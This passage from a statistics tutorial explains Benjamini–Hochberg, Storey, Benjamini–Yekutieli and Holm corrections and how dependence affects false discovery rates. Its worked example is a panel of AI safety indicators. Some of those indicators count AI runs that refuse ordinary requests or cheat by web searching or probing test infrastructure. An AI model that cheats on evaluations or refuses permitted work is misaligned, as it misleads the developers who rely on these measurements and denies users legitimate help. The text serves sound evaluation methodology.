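| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.0333 |
| 11 | 0.4262 | 0.0367 |
| 12 | 0.5719 | 0.0400 |
| 13 | 0.6528 | 0.0433 |
| 14 | 0.7590 | 0.0467 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.0500 |

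Nine of the 15 p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni at 0.05 has a threshold of 0.0033 and rejects three nulls, one about allergic reactions and two about bleeding. BH also rejects a fourth, about deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 is below 4 × 0.05/15 = 0.0133 and every larger p-value is above its own threshold. The trial's investigators had reported substantially lower mortality in hospital without correcting for multiple tests, and Benjamini and Hochberg conclude that the BH result gives this claim adequate support.

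That conclusion is slightly too strong. As with the weapons flags earlier, an FDR of 5% for the whole list doesn't mean that the mortality result itself has at most a 5% chance of being false. The 1995 theorem also assumes independent tests, but these outcomes come from the same patients, and a patient who bleeds badly is presumably more likely to die.

BH's gain in power over Bonferroni depends on how many nulls are false. In the 1995 simulations, with 32 independent tests and every null false, BH detected 65% of the effects and Bonferroni 42%. With four tests and half the nulls true, the figures were 70% and 62%.

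BH can also be less sensitive to how one groups the tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, reanalysed a study of low-level lead exposure in children, which had 35 outcomes in three groups. Hochberg's procedure, which controls the FWER, found six effects when applied to each group separately and two when applied to all 35 outcomes together, while BH found nine either way.

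### Why the FDR equals π0α

The proof assumes that each true null's p-value is uniform, meaning that it falls at or below $t$ with probability exactly $t$, and that it is independent of all the other p-values. The p-values of dangerous indicators may depend on one another in any way. Benjamini and Hochberg argued by induction on the number of tests. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a shorter argument that replaces one p-value with zero.

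Write $\alpha_r = r\alpha/m$ for the line at rank $r$, and $R$ for the number of flags. When $R = r$, the indicators that fire are those with p-values at or below $\alpha_r$. The false discovery proportion is therefore

$$\text{FDP} = \sum_{\text{true nulls } i}\;\sum_{r=1}^{m} \frac{1}{r}\,\mathbf{1}\{P_i \le \alpha_r,\; R = r\}.$$

For a true null $i$, let $R_i$ be the number of flags on the panel when the p-value $P_i$ is replaced with 0. Only the other p-values affect $R_i$, so it is independent of $P_i$.

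The replacement is harmless for the following reason. $R$ is the largest $r$ for which at least $r$ p-values are at or below $\alpha_r$. If $P_i$ is already at or below $\alpha_r$, changing it to 0 does not alter how many p-values are at or below $\alpha_r$ or any higher line. Those counts alone decide whether the largest qualifying rank is $r$. So when $P_i \le \alpha_r$, we have $R = r$ exactly when $R_i = r$, and we can put $R_i$ in place of $R$. By independence, each term then has the expected value

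$$\frac{1}{r}\,\Pr(P_i \le \alpha_r)\,\Pr(R_i = r) \;=\; \frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{r\alpha}{m}\cdot\Pr(R_i = r) \;=\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\,\Pr(R_i = r).$$

An indicator with a p-value of 0 always fires, so $R_i$ is at least 1 and the probabilities $\Pr(R_i = r)$ add up to 1. Each true null contributes $\alpha/m$, and there are $m_0$ of them:

$$\text{FDR} = \frac{m_0\,\alpha}{m} = \pi_0\,\alpha.$$

The $r$ cancels because the lines rise in proportion to the rank, so the FDR does not depend on how strongly the dangerous indicators stand out. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that this is special to BH's lines. If the lines rose faster than in proportion to the rank, the FDR would increase as the real dangers became more obvious.

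On the panel, $\Pr(P_i \le \alpha_r)$ is smaller than $r\alpha/m$ instead of equal to it, because bad runs come in whole numbers. A p-value at or below the first line, 0.005, requires at least 5 bad runs, which have probability 0.0034 when the true rate is 1%. A p-value at or below the sixth line, 0.030, requires at least 4, which have probability 0.018. The rest of the proof still holds, with an inequality in place of the equality. A true rate below 1% makes these probabilities smaller still. If all 20 rates are exactly 1% and the results are independent, BH at 0.10 raises a false alarm on about 6.7% of panels.

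### Using the slack: Storey's estimate

The factor π0 is a second source of slack, as it was for Bonferroni. A developer who knew π0 could run BH at α/π0 and still keep the FDR at or below α.

Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, estimates π0 from the large p-values, which come mostly from true nulls. If true nulls have uniform p-values, a share 1 − λ of them will be above any chosen λ, so

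$$\hat\pi_0 = \frac{\#\{i : p_i > \lambda\}}{(1-\lambda)\,m}.$$

A later version adds 1 to the count as a safety margin. Meah and Döhler (2023) prove in *Improved null proportion estimators for multiple discrete tests with plug-in FDR control* that BH with this estimate controls the FDR when the p-values are independent.

The gain can be large. In the heart attack trial, four p-values are above 0.5, so with λ = 0.5 the later version estimates (1 + 4)/0.5 = 10 true nulls instead of 15. The line at rank $k$ rises from 0.0033$k$ to 0.005$k$, and BH rejects eight nulls instead of four. In Storey's simulations of 1,000 independent tests, with only 10% of the nulls true, the new method detected 37% of the effects and BH detected 7% at the same estimated FDR. With 40% of the nulls true, BH detected 20% and the new method still detected 37%.

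Estimating the number of true nulls doesn't help with the panel of 20. Nine p-values are above 0.5, so the estimate is (1 + 9)/0.5 = 20 true nulls, the whole panel. Part of the reason is again that bad runs come in whole numbers. An indicator with a true rate of exactly 1% has a p-value above 0.5 whenever it shows 0 or 1 bad runs, which happens 74% of the time rather than 50%. In a simulation with 500 true nulls and discrete data, Meah and Döhler found that the median estimate was 1.6 times the true number. One of their remedies is to divide by the actual probability, here 0.74, which lowers the panel's estimate to 13.6. The line at rank 8 then rises to 0.059, which is still below the p-value of 0.079, and BH flags the same six indicators.

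Dependence is a more serious problem for Storey's estimate. Suppose the panel consists of 20 copies of one harmless indicator with a uniform p-value. With λ = 0.5, half of all panels will have no p-value above λ. In those panels, the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2 true nulls, the line at rank 20 is 20 × 0.10/2 = 1, and all 20 indicators fire. The FDR is therefore 50% at a nominal level of 10%, while plain BH on the same panel has an FDR of exactly 10%. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (2026) notes that Storey's approach also works under "weak dependence", which requires the effects of dependence to average out as the number of tests grows. That is little help for 20 indicators that share one judge model, so plain BH is the better choice for them.

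### Positive regression dependence

Plain BH still controls the false discovery rate with the 20 copies because they are positively dependent. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved this in general under positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS), where the subset is the set of true nulls.

The definition uses increasing sets. A set $A$ of possible p-value lists is increasing if raising any of the p-values in a list never takes the list out of $A$. "BH flags at most five indicators" describes such a set, since higher p-values can only reduce the number of flags. The p-values satisfy PRDS if, for every true null $i$ and every increasing set $A$,

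$$\Pr\big((P_1,\dots,P_m) \in A \;\big|\; P_i \le x\big) \quad \text{never decreases as } x \text{ increases.}$$

In words, when a harmless indicator looks cleaner, the rest of the panel must not tend to look worse. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *False discovery rate control with compound p-values*, give a similar informal reading. (The 2001 definition conditions on $P_i = x$, which is slightly stricter. Wang uses the version above.)

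The proof changes at the point where it used independence. Without independence, the contribution of a true null is at most $\alpha/m$ times

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m} \Pr(R = r \mid P_i \le \alpha_r).$$

These probabilities have different conditions, so in general they could add up to more than 1. PRDS prevents this. Let $\beta_r = \Pr(R \ge r \mid P_i \le \alpha_r)$. Loosening the condition from $P_i \le \alpha_r$ to $P_i \le \alpha_{r+1}$ can only make a long list of flags less likely, so

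$$\Pr(R \ge r+1 \mid P_i \le \alpha_r) \;\ge\; \beta_{r+1}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \Pr(R = r \mid P_i \le \alpha_r) \;\le\; \beta_r - \beta_{r+1}.$$

When we sum over $r$, all the terms cancel except $\beta_1 - \beta_{m+1}$. Here $\beta_1$ is 1, because a p-value at or below $\alpha/m$ guarantees at least one flag, and $\beta_{m+1}$ is 0, because there are only $m$ indicators. So each true null contributes at most $\alpha/m$, and the FDR is at most $\pi_0\alpha$.

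Even under PRDS, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits only the average proportion of rejections that are false. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* points out that identical tests satisfy PRDS, although one false rejection then means that every null is falsely rejected.

The main case is one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, where high values count as evidence of danger. PRDS holds if the statistic of every true null has a nonnegative correlation with every other statistic. To see why, suppose the statistic $X_i$ of a true null has the value $x$. The other statistics are still normal, with means

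$$\mathbb{E}(X_j \mid X_i = x) = \mu_j + \frac{\sigma_{ij}}{\sigma_{ii}}\,(x - \mu_i),$$

where the $\mu$ are means and the $\sigma$ covariances, and with a spread that does not depend on $x$. If no $\sigma_{ij}$ is negative, a larger $x$ moves every other statistic up or leaves it where it was. Two dangerous indicators may be correlated with each other in either direction, since the condition starts only from true nulls. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) applies the same argument after fixing the values of factors that all the tests share. Two-sided tests, which look for deviations in both directions, need stronger assumptions, but the panel's tests are one-sided.

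The panel's counts are so small that their distributions are far from normal, so nonnegative correlations are not enough to establish PRDS. Another case in Benjamini and Yekutieli fits these counts better. PRDS also holds when the dependence comes from a single hidden variable, provided that the results are independent of one another given its value and each tends to rise with it.

### When AI indicators plausibly meet the condition

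PRDS concerns only how chance errors in the indicators would move together if the developer tested the same model again. Differences between models do not affect whether it holds, even though cautious models may refuse more harmless requests and answer fewer harmful ones than bold models do.

A shared capability can vary from one test session to the next, for example because a coding tool is faulty. If this variation raises or lowers every rate together, the quality of the tool is a hidden variable of the kind that guarantees PRDS. The severity of a shared judge is another such variable, provided that a severe judge is severe about everything it scores.

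Such swings can also make the individual p-values invalid, and PRDS does not fix this. Suppose a harmless indicator's rate is 0.5% in half of all sessions and 1.5% in the other half. The average is 1%, but about 0.9% of sessions have 5 or more bad runs, compared with the 0.34% that the binomial formula gives. BH's guarantee can fail even if such errors cancel out across the panel, with a judge too harsh on some indicators and too lenient on others. Barber and Samworth study p-values that are valid only on average across the true nulls. For these p-values, BH's FDR stays below 1.93α under independence, but under PRDS it can exceed α by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

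A shared baseline also creates positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli show that comparing several treatments with one control group satisfies PRDS, at least for normally distributed data. A developer who compares five candidate models with the same released model is in a similar position. If the released model scores unusually well by chance, all five candidates look worse by comparison. Comparing every model with every other is different, because when one model scores badly by chance, it looks worse and the models compared with it look better. Benjamini and Yekutieli say that PRDS fails for such pairwise comparisons, though simulations suggested that BH still controlled the FDR.

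Indicators that trade off are the clearest problem. A panel might have one indicator for harmful compliance (answering requests the model should refuse) and one for excessive refusal. Many answers are partial, and a judge who leans towards calling them compliance will raise the first count and lower the second. If either null is true, PRDS fails. If both indicators are truly above 1%, the trade-off does no harm, but the developer doesn't know that in advance. Clinical trials have a milder version of this problem. Benjamini and Yekutieli argue that a patient's general health pushes all outcomes in the same direction, while a treatment may push outcomes in opposite directions, but only those it really affects.

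Counts for mutually exclusive categories are also negatively correlated. If a judge assigns each cheating run to one type of cheating, a run that counts towards web searching cannot count towards probing the test infrastructure. With rates of 1%, however, the correlation is only about −0.01, which is unlikely to matter much.

The developer can rarely tell from the data which situation they are in. Two independent indicators that are each bad in 1% of runs are both bad in one run in 10,000 on average. A panel with 100 runs therefore cannot show whether two indicators are bad together less often than they would be if independent, so the developer has to justify PRDS from knowledge of how the prompts, tools and judges work.

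PRDS is sufficient for BH to control the FDR but not necessary, so a panel that fails PRDS may still have an FDR of at most α. Xu and colleagues mention other sufficient conditions, as well as a closed version of BH that improves on the original under PRDS. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction controls the FDR under arbitrary dependence, but it lowers every p-value threshold.

If the trade-off is between two identifiable groups, the developer can also test them separately. Suppose ten of the panel's indicators measure doing too much and ten measure refusing too much, and PRDS is plausible within each group. The developer can run BH on each group at 0.05 and merge the two lists. The share of false flags on the merged list is at most the larger of the two groups' shares, and so at most their sum. The FDR of the merged list is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, however the groups depend on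 each other.

The lines still rise in steps of 0.005, since 0.05/10 equals 0.10/20, but each indicator is now ranked only within its own group. If all six indicators with 4 or more bad runs are in one group, all six fire. If they are split three and three, an indicator with 4 bad runs has a rank of at most 3, where the line is 0.015. Its p-value exceeds that, so only the three indicators that Bonferroni flagged fire.

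## What dependence can do to Benjamini–Hochberg, and what the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction costs

Splitting the panel only helps a developer who knows which indicators trade off. Without that knowledge, the developer needs a limit on how badly BH can fail under the worst possible dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved one in 2001. Whatever the joint behaviour of the p-values,

$$\text{FDR} \le \pi_0\,\alpha\,H_m, \qquad H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1m.$$

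The factor $H_m$, a harmonic number, grows roughly like the logarithm of $m$. It is 3.60 for 20 indicators, 5.19 for 100 and 7.49 for 1,000.

### Deriving the bound

BH's lines cut the range from 0 to α into $m$ steps of width $\alpha/m$. For a true null $i$ with a p-value of at most α, let $J_i$ be the number of the step that contains the p-value. If BH flags $R$ indicators, it flags only those with p-values at or below $R\alpha/m$, so it can flag indicator $i$ only if $R \ge J_i$. A false flag adds $1/R$ to the false discovery proportion, which is then at most $1/J_i$. Therefore

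$$\text{FDR} \;\le\; \sum_{\text{true nulls } i} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{P_i \le \alpha\}}{J_i}\right].$$

A uniform p-value lands on each step with probability $\alpha/m$, so each true null contributes at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac1j\cdot\frac{\alpha}{m} = \frac{\alpha H_m}{m},$$

and $m_0$ of them contribute at most $\pi_0\alpha H_m$. Dependence plays no part, because the number of flags $R$ has dropped out and each term involves a single p-value.

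This argument is close to one of two short proofs in Wang, and it also covers p-values that are valid but not uniform. The quantity $1/J_i$ never increases as the p-value rises, and a valid p-value is at least as likely as a uniform one to exceed any given number, so its average contribution is no larger than a uniform one's. Some other proofs are less general. *Sequential FDR and pFDR control under arbitrary dependence* (2024) points out that one of them bounds the probability of each step separately, which in effect requires uniform p-values, and p-values computed from counts of bad runs are not uniform.

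For the panel of 20, whole-number counts actually tighten the bound. At α = 0.10 each step is 0.005 wide. If an indicator's true rate is exactly 1%, it has 5 or more bad runs with probability 0.0034 (step 1), exactly 4 with probability 0.0149 (step 4) and exactly 3 with probability 0.0610 (step 16). It contributes at most

$$0.0034 + \frac{0.0149}{4} + \frac{0.0610}{16} \approx 0.011,$$

and 20 such indicators contribute 0.22. So BH at 0.10 has an FDR of at most 22% on this panel under any dependence, where the general formula gives 36%.

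### A panel that attains the bound

The general formula allows no improvement for uniform p-values. Guo and Rao (2008), in *On control of the false discovery rate under no assumption of dependency*, constructed a joint distribution that reaches it exactly. Their construction is simplest when all $m$ nulls are true:

1. Draw a number $n$ between 1 and $m$, where each $n$ has probability $\alpha/n$. With the remaining probability, $1-\alpha H_m$, draw nothing and give every indicator a p-value above α.
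2. If a number was drawn, pick $n$ indicators at random and give them all the same p-value, chosen uniformly from step $n$.
3. Give all the other indicators a p-value above α.

Taken alone, each indicator's p-value lands on step $n$ with probability $(\alpha/n)(n/m) = \alpha/m$, as a uniform p-value should. But whenever the draw produces a number $n$, exactly $n$ p-values are at or below the $n$-th line, and BH flags all $n$. Every flag is false, so the FDR is the probability of drawing a number, $\alpha H_m$. With 20 indicators at 0.10, BH raises one false flag in 10% of panels, two in 5%, three in 3.3% and so on up to all twenty in 0.5%, so 36% of panels have at least one false flag.

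BH normally protects against false alarms because it flags a moderately small p-value only when enough others are also small. A harmless indicator with a p-value of 0.028 is on step 6, so BH flags it only if at least five others are similarly low, which rarely happens when the results are independent. In Guo and Rao's construction, exactly five others are always that low.

It is hard to think of a shared prompt or judge that would produce this. The construction is even stranger when some nulls are false, because a dangerous indicator may then tend to have higher p-values than a harmless one. Guo and Rao report that a referee called the example "very artificial", and Benjamini and Yekutieli call an earlier worst case, for the global null, "quite bizarre". The harmonic bound is therefore a poor forecast of the false discovery rate in practice, although it does limit how high the rate can go.

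### The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure on the panel

The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure (BY) divides the nominal level by $H_m$ and then runs BH. By the bound above, its FDR is at most $\pi_0\alpha$ under arbitrary dependence. With 20 indicators and α = 0.10, BY runs BH at level 0.10/3.60 = 0.028, so its p-value thresholds rise by 0.0014 per rank, compared with 0.005 for uncorrected BH. Holm's threshold at rank $k$ is $\alpha/(m-k+1)$.

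| Rank $k$ | Bad runs | p-value | BH line | BY line | Holm bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.000071 | 0.005 | 0.0014 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.00053 | 0.010 | 0.0028 | 0.0053 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.0034 | 0.015 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.0056 | 0.0059 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.0069 | 0.0063 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | 0.0067 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.079 | 0.035 | 0.0097 | 0.0071 |
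| 8 | 3 | 0.079 | 0.040 | 0.0111 | 0.0077 |

BY flags the same three indicators as Holm, but not the three with 4 bad runs that BH also flags. BY would flag an indicator with 4 bad runs only if at least 14 indicators had 4 or more.

Part of that loss is avoidable, because BY corrects for uniform p-values that this panel can't produce. Suppose the developer runs BH at 0.068 instead. The steps are then 0.0034 wide. Six or more bad runs fall on step 1, five on step 2 and four on step 6, while three are beyond the last step. With all 20 rates at 1%, the bound is

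$$20\left(0.00053 + \frac{0.0029}{2} + \frac{0.0149}{6}\right) \approx 0.09,$$

which is below 0.10. The sixth line is at 0.0204, above the p-value of 0.018, so all six indicators fire. The developer can calculate this level before testing, from the number of indicators, the number of runs and the tolerated rate, and must do so, because a level chosen to fit the results has no guarantee. The calculation assumes nothing about how the indicators depend on one another, but it does need valid p-values, and so independent runs within each indicator.

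BY also covers p-values that are valid only on average across the true nulls. BH can exceed its level for such p-values even under positive dependence. Barber and Samworth cite a result by Armstrong that BH's FDR for them is at most $\alpha H_m$ under any dependence, so BY keeps the FDR at or below α. The proof above shows why, since it adds up one term for each true null and only the total matters.

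### When Holm does better

BY's threshold at rank $k$ is $k\alpha/(mH_m)$, while Bonferroni's is $\alpha/m$ at every rank, so BY is stricter until $k$ exceeds $H_m$. With 20 indicators, BY is stricter than Bonferroni at the first three ranks, and it first exceeds Holm's threshold, which also rises with rank, at rank 5. With 1,000 indicators, BY is stricter than Bonferroni at the first seven ranks.

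Suppose only two indicators on the panel have 5 bad runs and the other 18 have none or one. Holm flags both, since their p-value of 0.0034 is below its threshold of 0.005. BY flags neither, because its threshold for the second-smallest p-value is 0.0028. Holm is more powerful here and also gives a stronger guarantee, since it limits the chance of even one false alarm. BY does better when many indicators look moderately bad. If 14 of the 20 had 4 bad runs and the rest had none, BY would flag all 14 and Holm would flag none.

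Guo and Rao sought a smaller correction by using BH's thresholds in a step-down procedure, which starts at the smallest p-value and stops at the first one above its threshold. At the same level, this procedure never flags more indicators than BH, so it needs a smaller correction for arbitrary dependence. With 100 tests, the divisor is 3.55, compared with 5.19 for BY. With 20 tests, their formula gives 2.31, and the corrected procedure flags the same three indicators on the panel as BY.

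They illustrate the gain with a trial of a blood pressure drug. The eight p-values are 0.001, 0.003, 0.008, 0.010, 0.026, 0.208, 0.302 and 0.578. At a level of 0.05, BY rejects two nulls and their new step-down procedure rejects four. But Holm also rejects four (the fourth p-value exactly equals its threshold, 0.05/5 = 0.010), even though it controls a stricter error rate.

This makes Holm the natural choice over standard BY for a panel of about 20 indicators on which the developer expects only a few real dangers. The closed version of BY improves on the standard one without extra assumptions and flags at least as many indicators.

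### The conjecture about correlated Gaussian tests

Real test results are unlikely to behave like Guo and Rao's construction, so statisticians have also studied how more ordinary dependence affects Benjamini–Hochberg. In the standard Gaussian model, each test statistic is normal with a variance of 1 and has a mean of 0 if its null hypothesis is true. The correlations between the statistics are unknown. The panel's counts are too small for this model, which suits indicators with thousands of runs or with scores averaged over many prompts.

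One-sided tests with no negative correlations satisfy PRDS, so BH controls the false discovery rate for them. When some correlations are negative, the false discovery rate can exceed the chosen level even with two tests, though Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the excess as very small at conventional levels.

A developer would use two-sided tests to find which of many indicators have changed, for better or worse, between two versions of a model. PRDS is much harder to establish for these tests, even when all correlations are positive, because a shared shift moves some statistics away from zero and others toward it. Benjamini and Yekutieli left the two-sided case open in 2001.

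Most researchers came to believe that BH was safe for two-sided Gaussian tests whatever the correlations. Simulations kept supporting this view, and in 2010 Benjamini cited "convincing simutheoretical evidence", meaning part simulation and part theory. As late as 2023, Sarkar wrote that statisticians generally believed this and that a proof was urgently needed.

The conjecture is false. Dobriban (2026) published a counterexample in July in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro found the counterexample when Dobriban gave it the definition of BH and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 90 minutes, the model produced the example, the proof and the code for the numerical part. Dobriban then checked the whole argument.

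All the statistics in the example share one hidden variable $Z$, a standard normal number:

| Share of tests | Status | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | null true | $0.3Z$ + noise |
| 1% | null false | $2.4 - 0.3Z$ + noise |
| 3% | null false | $4.4 - 0.72Z$ + noise |

The noise is independent across tests and brings each variance to 1. At a nominal level of 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 whenever the number of tests is large enough.

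The true nulls rise with $Z$ while the real effects fall. When $Z = 3$, the true nulls centre on 0.9 instead of 0, and about 1.4% of them are more than 3 units from zero, five times the usual share. The larger group of real effects centres on 2.24 instead of 4.4, and only 14% of them are above 3, compared with 98% when $Z = 0$. A high $Z$ therefore produces more false flags and fewer true ones, so a larger share of the flags are false.

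Such values of $Z$ are rare, and most of the time BH keeps false discoveries below its target level. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, split the FDR by the value of $Z$ for a very large number of tests. The 94% of cases with $Z$ below 1.5 contribute 0.0078, less than their proportional share of 0.0090. The other 6% contribute 0.0038, about six times their share of 0.0006, which brings the total FDR to 0.0116.

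The proof works similarly. Once $Z$ is fixed, the noise is independent, so with enough tests the share of p-values below each threshold $t$ converges to a known curve. BH's threshold is the largest $t$ at which this curve reaches the line $t/\alpha$. The model's code divided the range of $Z$ from −5 to 5 into 1,000 intervals, computed a lower bound on the false discovery proportion in each, and summed the bounds, rigorously controlling rounding errors.

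The violation is small and may appear only with a very large number of tests. In Dobriban's simulations, the estimate was clearly above 0.01 with 20,000 tests (0.01036), but not with 5,000 or 10,000.

### How large the excess can be

Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found much worse cases. With enough tests and the least favourable correlations, Gaussian tests can come arbitrarily close to the FDRs in the table. The true worst-case FDR may be higher.

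| Nominal level | One-sided tests | Two-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| 0.10 | 0.152 | 0.121 |
| 0.20 | 0.280 | 0.231 |

At a nominal level of 0.10, the FDR can thus reach at least 1.52 times that level for one-sided tests and 1.21 times for two-sided tests. The ratio grows without limit as the level falls, roughly like $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}$, so no fixed safety factor works at every level.

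For one-sided tests, the harmless indicators in Lei's construction have positive correlations with one another and negative correlations with the dangerous ones. A hidden variable again drives them all. Lei tunes the dangerous indicators so that BH's threshold falls where the excess of false alarms is greatest. If the hidden variable is $y$ standard deviations above its average, the false discovery proportion approaches $\alpha e^{y^2/2}$, up to a maximum of 1. When the variable is below average, the proportion stays at α. At α = 0.10, this means 16% false flags at $y = 1$, 74% at $y = 2$ and 100% from $y = 2.15$. Averaging over the normal distribution of $y$ gives

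$$\frac{\alpha}{2} + \frac{\alpha\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}}{\sqrt{\pi}} + \Pr\!\left(y > \sqrt{2\ln(1/\alpha)}\right) = 0.050 + 0.086 + 0.016 = 0.152.$$

An AI panel could have a milder form of this structure if the model is harmless on compliance but refuses too many ordinary requests, because compliance and refusal indicators trade off. In sessions where the judge counts more of the partial answers as compliance, the harmless compliance indicators look worse and the bad refusal indicators look better.

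With few tests, the known violations are smaller. Lyu and Wang (2026), in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, construct a case with eight one-sided tests in which the FDR is 1.05 times the nominal level, or 0.105 when the nominal level is 0.10. They also show that with at most three tests, the largest FDR occurs when every null is true. If every null is true and no correlation is positive, the FDR is at most about $\alpha + \alpha^2/2$ for small $\alpha$, however many tests there are.

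An ordinary-looking example suggests that modest correlations do little harm. In *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, Wei computed the FDR for 199 true nulls with pairwise correlations of 0.09 and one strong effect with a correlation of −0.3 to each of them. For one-sided tests, the FDR was 0.988 times the nominal level at 0.05 and 1.011 times at 0.005, so the same panel can stay below one nominal level and slightly exceed another.

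### An upper limit that ignores the number of tests

The harmonic bound grows with the number of tests, and for years nobody knew whether the worst Gaussian case does too. In November 2026, Wei proved that it does not. For Gaussian tests with any correlations,

$$\text{FDR} \le u\left(1 + \ln\frac1u\right), \qquad u = \begin{cases} 2e\,\pi_0\alpha & \text{for one-sided tests} \\ e\,\pi_0\alpha & \text{for two-sided tests,}\end{cases}$$

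as long as $u$ is below 1. Here $e$ is 2.718. Only the statistics of the true nulls need to be Gaussian, and the dangerous indicators can depend on them in any way.

The proof starts from a fact about BH that holds in every run. Suppose that at least a share $x$ of the $R$ flags are false. Then at least $xR$ true nulls have p-values at or below $R\alpha/m$, which is a suspicious cluster of small p-values among the true nulls alone. Wei shows that for Gaussian statistics a cluster that strong occurs with probability at most $u/x$. So

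$$\Pr(\text{FDP} \ge x) \le \min\left(1, \frac{u}{x}\right),$$

and integrating over $x$ from 0 to 1 gives $u + u\ln(1/u)$.

This guarantee requires a lower nominal level than BY does. If all nulls may be true, keeping the limit at 0.10 requires $u$ = 0.0205, which gives a nominal level of 0.0038 for one-sided tests and 0.0075 for two-sided tests. BY lowers the level only to 0.028 with 20 indicators and 0.013 with 1,000. If the panel's statistics were Gaussian, BH at 0.0038 would flag only the indicator with 7 bad runs.

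BY's level keeps falling as the number of tests grows, so Wei's must eventually be the higher one. For one-sided tests, the two are equal when

$$\frac{0.10}{H_m} = 0.00376, \quad\text{or}\quad H_m = 26.6.$$

Since $H_m$ is close to $\ln m + 0.577$, this happens at about 200 billion tests. For two-sided tests, it happens when $H_m$ reaches 13.3, at about 330,000 tests. Some genetic studies are that large, but no panel of danger indicators is.

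The true worst case is probably much milder than Wei's limit. Lei's formula for one-sided tests reaches 0.10 at a nominal level of about 0.063, so the highest level safe for any number of Gaussian tests is between 0.0038 and 0.063. Lei conjectures that the formula has the right growth rate and leading constant as the level approaches zero, and reports that neither Lei nor GPT-5.6 Sol could disprove this. Wei proved the conjecture for statistics that depend on any fixed number of hidden variables plus independent noise. Many realistic sources of dependence, such as a few shared judges and tools, might fit this case.

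### Weak and decaying correlations

Two other results from November 2026 restrict the correlations and get closer to BH's nominal level, at least in theory. *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (Zhang, 2026) studies the case in which every null is true, where the FDR is the chance that BH flags anything. For each number of tests, this chance is at most α for every set of correlations when α is small enough. With three tests, the bound also holds at α = 0.05. With enough tests, it holds at ordinary levels too, provided each statistic correlates with no more than a fixed number of others or the statistics form small independent blocks.

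Zhang's theorems don't cover panels in which some dangers are real, and Dobriban's and Lei's counterexamples both require real effects. Except in the case of three tests, the theorems also don't give numerical values for how small the level or how large the number of tests must be. A developer can't yet use them to choose a level for a panel of 20 indicators.

Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, do allow real effects. They arrange the tests in a line and assume that the correlation between two tests shrinks with their distance $d$ at least as fast as $1/(\ln d)^{1+\epsilon}$ for some positive $\epsilon$, which is very slow decay. The correlations may have either sign. The FDR is then at most α times a factor that doesn't grow with the number of tests.

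The factor is large, however. With 10,000 one-sided tests, all nulls true and correlations below 0.01, it is almost 10 at a nominal level of 0.10, so it only limits the FDR to slightly less than 100%. At a nominal level of 0.01, the factor is at least 24.8, compared with 9.8 for the harmonic bound. The assumption also fits genes along a chromosome or measurements over time better than it fits danger indicators. A panel of indicators has no natural order, and if one judge scores them all, the first can be as strongly correlated with the last as with the second.

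### Why single panels swing when the average does not

All these bounds concern the average over repeated panels. Correlation usually has a much larger effect on individual panels, and Sun explains why with an exact identity. If BH's threshold is $\tau = \alpha R/m$ and $\hat G_0(\tau)$ is the share of true nulls with p-values at or below it, then

$$\text{FDP} = \pi_0\,\alpha \cdot \frac{\hat G_0(\tau)}{\tau}.$$

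For uniform p-values and any fixed threshold $t$, the ratio $\hat G_0(t)/t$ averages exactly 1, however the tests depend on one another. But in any one run, correlated noise can push the ratio far above or below 1, because the p-values of many true nulls move together. The FDR differs from $\pi_0\alpha$ only to the extent that BH's threshold is related to these swings.

That relation often helps BH. When the noise spreads out, more true nulls have small p-values, so BH flags more indicators and its threshold rises. At a higher threshold the excess of true nulls is relatively smaller, which partly offsets the increase. The offset fails when the noise moves real effects and true nulls in opposite directions, as in Dobriban's example.

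Sun simulated 10,000 two-sided tests with 90% of the nulls true and α = 0.10, so $\pi_0\alpha$ is 9%. The simulated correlations had no systematic relation to the size or direction of the real effects.

| Typical correlation between tests | Mean FDP | Standard deviation of the FDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.07 | 8.9% | 3.8% |
| 0.10 | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.14 | 8.9% | 7.3% |

The mean hardly moves, while a typical correlation of just 0.10 makes the standard deviation almost five times as large.

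Results can be worse with real noise. Sun also built 1,000 data sets from measurements of gene activity in human liver samples, adding artificial effects to 10% of the genes so that the true answers were known. BH at 0.10 had an average FDP of 8.0%, below its target, but the standard deviation was 12.8%. The average FDP was 27% in the fifth of the data sets with the highest FDPs and 1.5% in the fifth with the lowest.

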